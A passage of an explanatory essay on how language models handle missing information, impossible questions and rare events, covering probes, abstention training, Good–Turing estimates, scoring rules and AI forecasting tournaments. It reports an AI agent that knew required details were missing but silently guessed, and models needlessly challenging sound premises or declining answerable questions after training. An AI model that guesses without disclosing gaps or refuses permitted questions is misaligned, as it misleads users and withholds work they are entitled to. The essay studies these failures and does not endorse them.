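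*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) addressed some of these objections. It used pairs of closely matched mathematics and programming questions, with one question in each pair breaking a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answered that it was zero. Across 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the probe ranked an impossible question above a possible one about 94% of the time, before the model began its answer.

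A follow-up experiment tested whether the signal affected behaviour. It added or subtracted the pattern that marked impossible questions in the activations of four of the models while they were writing. Adding the pattern made some models more likely to object that a question was invalid, and subtracting it made them less likely to. In the clearest cases, the pattern changed behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random one did. A language model did most of the labelling of these replies, and the effect was much clearer in some models than in others. Even so, this is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the models can use the signal.

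Du and Hu found that the pattern had almost nothing in common with the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. The similarity was 0.087, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Training a model to refuse to help with crimes may therefore do little to improve how it handles impossible questions. Du and Hu limit their claims to questions that break a formal rule, which is the most bounded kind of unanswerable question.

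### Failing to notice and failing to say so

Gu and colleagues measured the two failures separately by using a language model to check whether other models' written reasoning mentioned that something was missing, and whether those models abstained in their final answers. In a check of 200 abstentions, the reasoning had mentioned the gap every time. All the unanswerable questions can therefore be divided into three groups, as the table does for two models before and after a special form of training.

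| Model | Abstained | Noticed the gap but answered | Didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| The same after training | 89% | under 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| The same after training | 72% | under 1% | 27% |

Before the training, in a third of the DeepSeek model's mistakes and two-fifths of Qwen's, the model noticed the missing fact in its written reasoning but didn't say so in its answer. In the rest, the written reasoning showed no sign that the model had noticed. A probe might find such signs in the activations for some of those cases, but the table doesn't support the idea that models nearly always recognise a missing fact and just fail to mention it.

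The training made the model state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it decided the answer was no. This almost eliminated cases where the model noticed a gap and answered anyway. Replies to unanswerable questions also got shorter, falling from an average of about 2,600 tokens to 349 for the DeepSeek model. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also links shorter reasoning with better abstention.

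To the extent that models detect missing information but fail to report it, "models don't know what they don't know" is a poor description of the problem. This failure is also fairly easy to fix, because the model has already detected the gap and only needs to act on it. A user can ask in a separate message whether anything is missing before asking for the answer, or a developer can use a probe to flag questions with missing information. A failure to detect the gap is harder to fix. After the training, Qwen still didn't mention the missing fact in over a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and instructing a model to report gaps can't help when it hasn't detected one.

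### Asking for what is missing

When a fact is missing but obtainable, such as the weight of a dog whose owner can weigh it, asking for it is usually more useful than refusing to answer. To do this, a model has to notice that something is missing, work out which fact it needs, and ask instead of guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues cite QuestBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether models can find the right question to ask in reasoning problems.

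The online lesson that describes the medical exam study also reports a May 2026 experiment by Su and Cardie on ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a request was ambiguous, the models often recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. In normal use they almost never asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, about 5% of the time. Giving the models documents to consult made requests easier to answer, but the models became even less likely to ask.

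The recognition rate may overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity, since a model that called every request ambiguous would score 100%. The low rate of asking counts against the view that models only lack context, because a model that doesn't ask for missing context often won't get it.

Failing to ask wastes more time when the task is long. The lesson's editor describes a project in which AI agents worked for four rounds of several hours each without producing what he wanted. When he asked why, an agent replied that it had known which details were missing and had guessed. A model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate, but the hours were lost either way. If answering a question takes a minute and a wrong guess wastes four hours, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 1 in 240.

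The delivery puzzle is harder than any of these tests because a model that checked its text for missing facts would correctly find none. The model would have to think of road closures itself before it could ask about the bridge.

### Needless doubts

Models can also query or refuse questions they could have answered. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model had explicitly challenged no false premises without this instruction. When given it, the model challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound premises, claiming, for example, that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin isn't an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound premises slightly more often than false ones.

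Giving the instruction only when a probe had flagged the question worked better. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The test had equal numbers of each, so precision, usually defined as the share of challenges aimed at a false premise, rose from 56% to 75%. This is a smaller gain than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. Llama also missed more false premises than before.

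Gu and colleagues' training also made the DeepSeek model worse at answering complete questions. The model had attempted all of them before the training, but afterwards it declined 7.6%, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. How much this matters depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 and the model performs as it did in the tests, the training would reduce unsupported answers from about 41 to 6, but the model would needlessly decline about 72 questions. At that rate, the training is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more than twice as much harm as a needless refusal, which is likely for the question about the dog's prednisone and unlikely for the one about the length of Julie's speech.

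## Leaving probability for events not on the list

Suppose the dispatcher lists what might make the van late and gives each cause a probability: 10% for heavy traffic, 2% for a closed bridge and 1% for a puncture. The puncture is rare but listed, whereas a film crew closing the road outside customer B is not on her list and has no probability unless she reserved some for unlisted causes. She can improve her estimate for the bridge by checking how often it has closed before, but she can't look up a cause she hasn't thought of.

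A prior probability is the probability someone gives an event before seeing evidence about the particular case. If someone had good priors for unexpected events, the rare events on their lists would happen about as often as their probabilities imply. Over many lists, the true outcome would also be missing about as often as the probability left for unlisted events implies.

This reserve is the catch-all, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes as an event that stands for "that which is not yet understood". Each discovery takes some of its probability. If the dispatcher keeps 5% in reserve and then thinks of film crews, she can give them 1% and leave 4% for whatever she still hasn't thought of, without changing her other figures. Karni and Vierø (2014) work out how a person's choices could reveal such a reserve, even for consequences that the person can't yet imagine. On Knight's view,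 a number like this usually has no sound basis, but a long record of past surprises can sometimes provide one.

### Faults that appear once in the log

Suppose the delivery company's garage has logged 200 van faults, and 14 kinds of fault appear in the log only once. Raw frequencies give zero probability that the next fault will be of a kind not in the log, because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they divide all the probability among the kinds already seen.

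According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a better answer while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They estimated the probability that the next case is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. Here that gives 14/200, or 7%.

This works because the next fault is in almost the same position as each of the 200 already logged. A mechanic who had seen the other 199 would find a logged fault new only if it was one of the 14 that appear once. Those 14 make up 7% of the log, so the chance that the next fault will be new is also about 7%.

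The 7% is a rough figure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is about 0.61/*n* in the worst case, where *n* is the number of cases. That means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points for 200 faults and 1.7 for 2,000. The error would be smaller for many logs.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. The cases aren't independent if a cold week drains thirty batteries. The source changes if electric vans replace the diesel ones, and the old log is then a poor guide to new kinds of fault. The estimate is therefore least reliable after the sort of change that brings many new kinds of fault.

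If every kind in the log has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though new kinds may still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without some assumption about how common the different kinds are, no formula is guaranteed to give an estimate whose percentage error shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

The estimate also depends on how the mechanic sorts the faults. If she treats a flat tyre on each wheel as a separate kind of fault, more kinds will appear only once and the figure will rise. The 7% covers all the unseen kinds together, so she can't use it to judge whether to expect a sticking door or an engine fire.

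*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same estimate to training text. The share of training examples that occur exactly once estimates the chance that a new example from the same source was never in the training text. If the examples are facts that follow no pattern, a model can't work out the missing ones, so it has to guess or abstain. The estimate can therefore help predict gaps in a model's knowledge, but only for questions that resemble its training text.

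### When a new possibility comes to light

The van is late, and the dispatcher gives heavy traffic a 60% probability of being the explanation and a long wait at customer A 40%. A colleague then suggests a third explanation, roadworks on the bridge, and she gives it 10%. Where should the 10% come from?

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities keep their relative odds. Traffic should therefore remain one and a half times as likely as a long wait. The two explanations now share 90%, which gives traffic 0.9 × 60% = 54% and the wait 0.9 × 40% = 36%. The name comes from running ordinary Bayesian updating backwards. If the dispatcher had started with 54%, 36% and 10% and then ruled out the roadworks, the other two would have risen to 60% and 40%.

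The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The dispatcher would also satisfy it by giving the roadworks 50%, traffic 30% and the wait 20%. The rule matters less to someone with a catch-all, who can take the 10% from it if it is large enough.

An objection is that whatever brings a new possibility to mind often carries information about the old ones too. Suppose the colleague says, "It could be the roadworks on the bridge. They started on Monday." Roadworks push cars onto other streets, so heavy traffic is now more likely relative to a long wait at customer A. The dispatcher might reasonably finish with 60% for traffic, 30% for the wait and 10% for the roadworks, which changes the odds of traffic against the wait from 3:2 to 2:1. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) points out that telling people something can both inform them and make them aware of new things, so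 their beliefs may change in subtle ways.

A defender of the rule can say that the dispatcher first makes room for the roadworks, keeping the old odds, and then updates on the news in the usual way. *Unforeseen Evidence* models growing awareness roughly like this. The defender's reply is sound, but it makes the rule hard to test, because an observer who sees only the beliefs before and after can't tell which step changed the odds. The same problem would arise if a researcher added a third explanation to a language model's prompt and checked whether its odds on the first two stayed at 3:2. A change wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

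### How much neglect of a rare event costs

Suppose the bridge has a 2% chance of being closed on any morning. One forecaster correctly says 2%, and another says 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 20. The two forecasters would still get nearly the same Brier score.

The expected Brier score of the 2% forecast is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.01960. For the 0.1% forecast it is 0.02 × 0.999² + 0.98 × 0.001² = 0.01996, which is about 2% worse.

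The logarithmic loss is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value for the 2% forecast is 0.02 × 3.912 + 0.98 × 0.0202 = 0.0980. For the 0.1% forecast it is 0.02 × 6.908 + 0.98 × 0.0010 = 0.1391, about 42% higher. The table adds two more forecasts of the same event.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Worse by | Expected logarithmic loss | Worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
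| 2% (correct) | 0.01960 | | 0.0980 | |
| 0.1% | 0.01996 | 2% | 0.1391 | 42% |
| 3.9% | 0.01996 | 2% | 0.1039 | 6% |
| 0% | 0.02000 | 2% | infinite | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, but they treat errors differently. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between two probabilities, while the logarithmic score reflects the relative difference. A forecast of 48.1% for an event with a 50% chance therefore has the same extra Brier penalty as a forecast of 0.1% for the bridge.

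*The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, because 0% is closer to 10%. But someone who believed the 0% forecast would take no precautions.

This matters whenever a surprise would cost far more than preparing for it. Suppose a standby van costs £10 a morning, missing the deliveries because of a closed bridge costs £1,000, and the chance of closure is 2%. Going without the van then costs £20 a morning on average, so the van is worth paying for. A dispatcher who believes the 0.1% forecast expects to lose only £1 a morning without the van, cancels it, and is £10 a morning worse off on average.

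Under the logarithmic loss, a single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the total infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare methods of estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When the rule penalized both kinds of error about equally, their own method did best in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, an older method that tended to overestimate could score better.

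Every scoring rule needs a large sample to compare forecasters reliably. Over 50 independent mornings, there is a 36% chance that the bridge never closes, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score under both rules. A calibration test with a few hundred questions, most of them about events with moderate probabilities, can therefore give a good overall score to a model that assigns far too little probability to rare events.

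Pretraining uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a language model when a rare continuation appears and the model had given it too little probability. This rewards good probabilities for text, which may not be good probabilities for rare events in the world.

### A parking ticket from an explorer

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. It used sets of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor." Replacing "doctor" with "patient" or "guest" makes the event unusual but possible, though "guest" has less to do with diseases. Replacing it with "medication", which fits the topic, or "stamp", which doesn't, makes the event impossible because neither can discover anything.

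For each sentence in a pair, the researchers added the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to its tokens, which gives the logarithm of the sentence's probability. The model was right if the possible sentence had the higher total. There were 154 pairs for each comparison in English and 57 in Mandarin. All the models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. The table shows how often three of them were right in English, using the sentence about the cure to illustrate each comparison.

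| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | BLOOM 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% | 43% |

In the last comparison, where guessing would give 50%, every model scored below chance in English, from 17% to 43%. The Mandarin scores ranged from 22% to 50%, so no model beat chance in either language. Models also tended to give a higher probability to "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer", presumably because brakes have more to do with cars.

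Larger models did no better on the hardest comparison. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, a family trained for research on how models develop. At the end of training, the smallest, with 14 million weights, scored 30% on this comparison, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 29%. On the easier comparison between "doctor" and "medication", the same increase in size raised the score from 61% to 92%.

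The experiment is narrow because every impossible sentence gives an inanimate thing a role that only a living one can have. The results may not apply to events that break a law of physics or biology. The models also gave common words higher probabilities than rare ones, which affected the scores whether or not the event was possible. The comparison that produced the worst scores was designed so that the topic of the sentence conflicted with its meaning.

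### What the probability of a sentence measures

People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. They rarely mention that somebody breathed, but they often write about murders and dragons. A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce these habits. So if a model gives "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" as the issuer of a parking ticket, this doesn't show that it believes a brake can issue one. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that people reading a story about an art museum also anticipate "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", even when either word would make the sentence describe something impossible.

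Grammar, meaning, topic and word frequency all affect the probability a language model gives a sentence, so a low probability doesn't show which of them is unusual. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, found that the models they tested gave even lower probabilities to sentences with an odd meaning than to ungrammatical ones.

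Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at the models' activations instead. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as chilling a drink with snow (improbable) and with fire (impossible), and recorded the activations at each sentence's final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction that separated the categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

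In models with at least 2 billion weights, this method matched or beat sentence probabilities, sometimes by a wide margin. It also worked on misleading pairs like those Michaelov and colleagues used, where sentence probabilities pointed the wrong way. The next table shows how well each measure from Gemma 2 9B predicted whether people would call an event possible. A simple statistical model, fitted to people's answers about other events, turned the measures into probabilities.

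| "Someone is about to..." | Predicted from sentence probability | Predicted from activations | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 57% | 9% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 59% | 94% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 63% | 67% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 60% | 25% | 5% |

Gemma 2 9B had the lowest English score on the hardest comparison in the earlier experiment, but its activations separate a clean car from a clean cloud very well. The earlier result is therefore only weak evidence that such models can't tell improbable events from impossible ones.

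Lepori and colleagues' method has limits too. It needed labelled examples to find the directions, and their largest model had 13 billion weights. Adding the directions to the activations of two small models made them write stranger sentences, which suggests that the models use this information, but the researchers call that evidence preliminary. More importantly for the dispatcher, a model can classify a bridge closure as improbable rather than impossible without distinguishing a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance.

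### Asking newer models for a number

The sentence experiment is difficult to repeat on the leading commercial models because many companies keep token probabilities private. Researchers can still ask these models to state probabilities in words or numbers.

Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven expressions of uncertainty. The models broadly followed the pattern of human answers but gave higher numbers than people do for negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The strongest models were consistent when translating from words to numbers and back. If such a model calls a closure "unlikely" based on a fairly high estimate, readers may think the risk is smaller than the model estimated. The study did not test whether the models estimate actual risks accurately.

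The available answers can also hide neglect of rare events. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), reasoning models rated how likely an effect was in a given situation from 0 to 100, on the same scale as human participants. The scale labels everything from 1 to 5 "almost no chance". That is detailed enough for everyday inferences, but the scale has no label for a one-in-a-thousand risk, which matters if the standby van is cheap and a missed round is expensive.

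*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to testing the fourth statement, that models give poor probabilities to unexpected events. It compared estimates from human experts with those from language models playing the part of experts. In a model of ransomware attacks, the human experts left more room for extreme outcomes as the assumed capabilities of AI increased, explaining that capabilities nobody had yet seen were harder to judge. The language models' estimates showed no such pattern and stayed closer to the middle of the range.

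One would expect this if models allow too little for surprises, but nobody knows the true risk, so the human experts may have allowed too much. The comparison also covers only one kind of attack, and the instruction to imitate an expert may have narrowed the models' range.

Multiple-choice questions offer a simple way to test how models handle a catch-all answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaced correct answers with "None of the above", much as Kadavath and colleagues did. The method works only for questions with a definite answer, such as the chemical symbol for gold. A model that knows the right symbol can reject the others, but the dispatcher has to allow for causes that no one has named.

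A more direct test would give a model several hundred late deliveries whose causes are on record but hidden from it. For each one, the model would list possible causes, give each a probability, and reserve some probability for causes not on the list. If it reserved 5% on average and the true cause was missing from 15% of its lists, the reserve should have been three times as large. The researchers would have to exclude causes as vague as "a problem on the road", since these could cover almost anything and make a small reserve look justified.

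## What forecasting results show about unexpected events

Forecasting tournaments provide the strongest evidence against the fourth statement, that language models give poor probabilities to unexpected events. Entrants assign probabilities to possible future events, such as an election result or a bankruptcy, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In 2026, the best AI systems caught up, or nearly caught up, with skilled human forecasters on several of these tests.

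The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### Parity on ForecastBench

Several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. The top system came from Cassi AI, and the others included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

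Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. The score is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Forecasting 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and so a score of 50, while perfect forecasts score 100.

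Cassi's system is a set of programs built around several language models. It splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and keeps only recent and relevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

"Parity" means that the gap between the system and the superforecasters was small enough that chance could explain it. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, and researchers usually reject equality only below 0.05. But a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily pass this test too. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

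The human forecasts in the comparison came from 39 superforecasters in July 2024, while the AI systems have answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute also warns that its own statistical adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

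### Help from the crowd

For the market questions, the prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, which is in effect the crowd's probability for the event. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that repeating this price would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

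Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price the forecasters had seen. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, and each was significantly better than the market when tested alone, without the correction.

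This matters for unexpected events because half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. An entrant could therefore give many unlikely events a sensible probability by copying the crowd, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a model could have estimated a probability such as 2% by itself. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, and the superforecasters saw the prices too.

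Past frequencies work well on the other half of the test. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tried a method that mostly counts how often a figure has risen over periods of the same length. Over 16 sets of ForecastBench questions, its average Brier score was 0.1841, almost the same as the 0.1839 of Wang's best system, which chose between several methods. On the share-price questions in one set, though, the counting method scored 0.2508, slightly worse than always saying 50%. It also can't help with an event that has no precedent.

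### Two contests on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast public events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres. Entrants could revise their forecasts, and those closest to the truth for longest won the most points.

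The winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. It beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. This suggests much of the skill now comes from general language models that anyone can rent, though luck also affects the result of a single tournament. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

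Metaculus had run a stricter comparison that spring. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for a team of leading bots. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means the two did equally well, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, it had been −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

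Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which heavily penalize giving a low probability to an event that then happens. If the bots made this mistake more often than people did, they would occasionally lose by a wide margin. Results from earlier contests fit that pattern slightly, but by spring 2026 it had nearly disappeared. The professionals won 64% of the questions, and many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. With only 99 questions, this is weak evidence against the fourth statement.

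General models with simpler support are further behind. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested five of them with the same search results and reports that all five did significantly worse than the market. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had been settled, had a Brier score of 0.208 against the market's 0.176. Without search results, the models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

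Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, plausibly argues that the specialised systems can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but he now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think.

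### Thirty Kickstarter projects

New businesses are a standard example of Knightian uncertainty, which makes them a useful test. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects started after the models' training data ended and were still raising money at the time of the forecasts.

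The models compared each of the 30 projects with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking and compared it with the amounts raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly. The human judges were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. Their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best judge ordered roughly 60% of the pairs correctly.

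Thirty projects is a small sample, even if the researchers draw many comparisons from it. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, and for 0.45 from about 0.1 to 0.7. Csaszar and colleagues report that the differences are significant. This can be true even though the intervals overlap, because everyone ranked the same projects. Picking the best of many models after the outcomes are known also makes the models look slightly better than they are.

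The result shows that a field can lack well-founded probabilities in Knight's sense and still be partly predictable. It is less informative about surprises, because a ranking contains no probabilities. A model could correctly rank a project twelfth while giving it no chance of becoming the sensation of the year.

### What a written question gives away

One Metaculus Cup question asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a ship called the *MV Hondius*. The outbreak had already begun when somebody wrote the question, so a forecaster had to estimate how far it would spread but didn't have to imagine an outbreak on a ship. Somebody planning the ship's voyages months earlier would have had to think of it unprompted, like the dispatcher and the film crew.

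Every tournament question gives this kind of help. It names an event, so the forecaster knows to consider it, and it usually lists the possible answers. Backtests, which test a model on old questions while hiding what happened next, have the same limit. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that backtests with questions from forecasting sites can cover only the events those sites listed.

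The questions are also short-range, with those in the Metaculus Cup extending about four months ahead. On ForecastBench, the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Most things don't change much in a few weeks, so a forecaster who expects little to happen will usually do well. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice suits a short tournament but may be poor for longer-term decisions, such as whether to build a factory on a flood plain.

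*FutureSim* (2026) relaxes some of these limits, although someone still has to decide what to ask about. Its 330 questions, drawn from news articles, have no answer choices, so an agent has to think of the possible outcomes itself and can name up to five. A test like this could also measure the catch-all if agents were free to leave some probability unassigned.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models can identify which unmentioned events will matter. Agents forecast an outcome from news available at an earlier date and diagrammed the events they predicted would lead to it. After the outcome was known, another program identified the five events that had mattered most. On average, the agents' diagrams contained only 9.8% of those five events.

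Most of this low score probably comes from the marking rather than a failure of imagination. An event counted as a match only if the wording was similar and the date was within seven days. Even when the agents could read everything up to the day before the outcome, they matched only 14.4%, although most of the events must have been in the news by then. It is therefore fairer to compare the 9.8% with 14.4% than with 100%. The agents did miss some events at the earlier date, but far fewer than the 9.8% alone suggests.

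### Questions that tournaments rarely ask

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, it asks how quickly their performance drops on other kinds of question.

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as "If the bridge closes, how late will the van be?" Planning for surprises depends on these questions, because a dispatcher who can't predict the effects of a closure can't judge how useful a standby van would be. The institute tested conditional questions about a year before the post and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI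 was still behind top superforecasters.

Causal questions are harder still. Suppose vans that take the bridge are late more often than vans that go around. The bridge may be slow, or dispatchers may choose it only when they are already behind schedule. A conditional forecast can be accurate without distinguishing between these explanations, but someone choosing the van's route needs to know which is right. Nobody can rerun the same morning in real life, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

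Long-range forecasts are hard to test because researchers may have to wait fifty years for the results. The post mentions one study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but the forecasters were people, not language models.

According to the post, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, during the year. One miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would get dozens of related questions wrong together, so a few years of misses may reflect one large mistake. People and models both made this mistake, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to models.

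### Looking for ways to be wrong

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, examined whether AI forecasters consider how they might be mistaken. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark the company used, which has 1,417 questions about late 2025 and a fixed collection of 15 million documents for agents to search. The company's own system had a Brier score 0.011 better than the best single agent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's score would worsen by about that much if it shifted every forecast by ten percentage points.

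*Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026) then compares the written reasons for each forecast, using ten habits of good human forecasters from a list associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the reasons for 1,367 questions and ranked the habits by how prominent they were. The table shows how often each of three habits ranked in the top three.

| Habit | FutureSearch's system | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
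|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how its own forecast could fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Asking how others would read the evidence | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Considering wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A wildcard here is an event outside any trend. For example, when asked which tennis player would end the year ranked first, the company's system considered the remote chance that Iga Świątek would enter an extra tournament at the last minute, win it, and then win every match at the season's final event.

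The table counts only the top three habits, so a model may have mentioned a wildcard in many more forecasts. Liptay and colleagues say the better forecaster differed from the rest mainly in attending to blind spots and considering "black swans". The figures support the first difference much more than the second. Even for the company's system, 2.9% is only about 40 of 1,367 questions.

Schwarz says the analysis doesn't show whether these habits cause better forecasts. The company's system writes sections headed "Strongest Arguments for Yes" and "Strongest Arguments for No", so some of the gap may come from a template. One of the models being compared did all the rating. To test for a cause, researchers could give the same agent the same documents with and without an instruction to list ways it might be wrong, then compare the forecast scores.

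Expert human forecasters also read the frontier agents' reasoning and mainly complained that the agents misjudged the incentives of political and business leaders, whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans, and how institutions work. A model may therefore fail to predict an event that is not a black swan, such as a minister quietly dropping a promised reform.

There is better evidence that written reasons in general are related to forecast accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to look for sixty patterns, including the consideration of wildcards, in over 55,000 explanations that people had written in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. A score combining all sixty patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters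 over a season. The score was better at identifying poor forecasters than the very best ones.

This supports the general method that FutureSearch used, but we can't tell from a combined score whether mentioning wildcards helped, because people who mention them may also look up past frequencies and check their sources. Even if mentioning wildcards goes with skill in people, a model trained on the writing of many good forecasters may only be imitating their style.

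### Saying in advance what will matter

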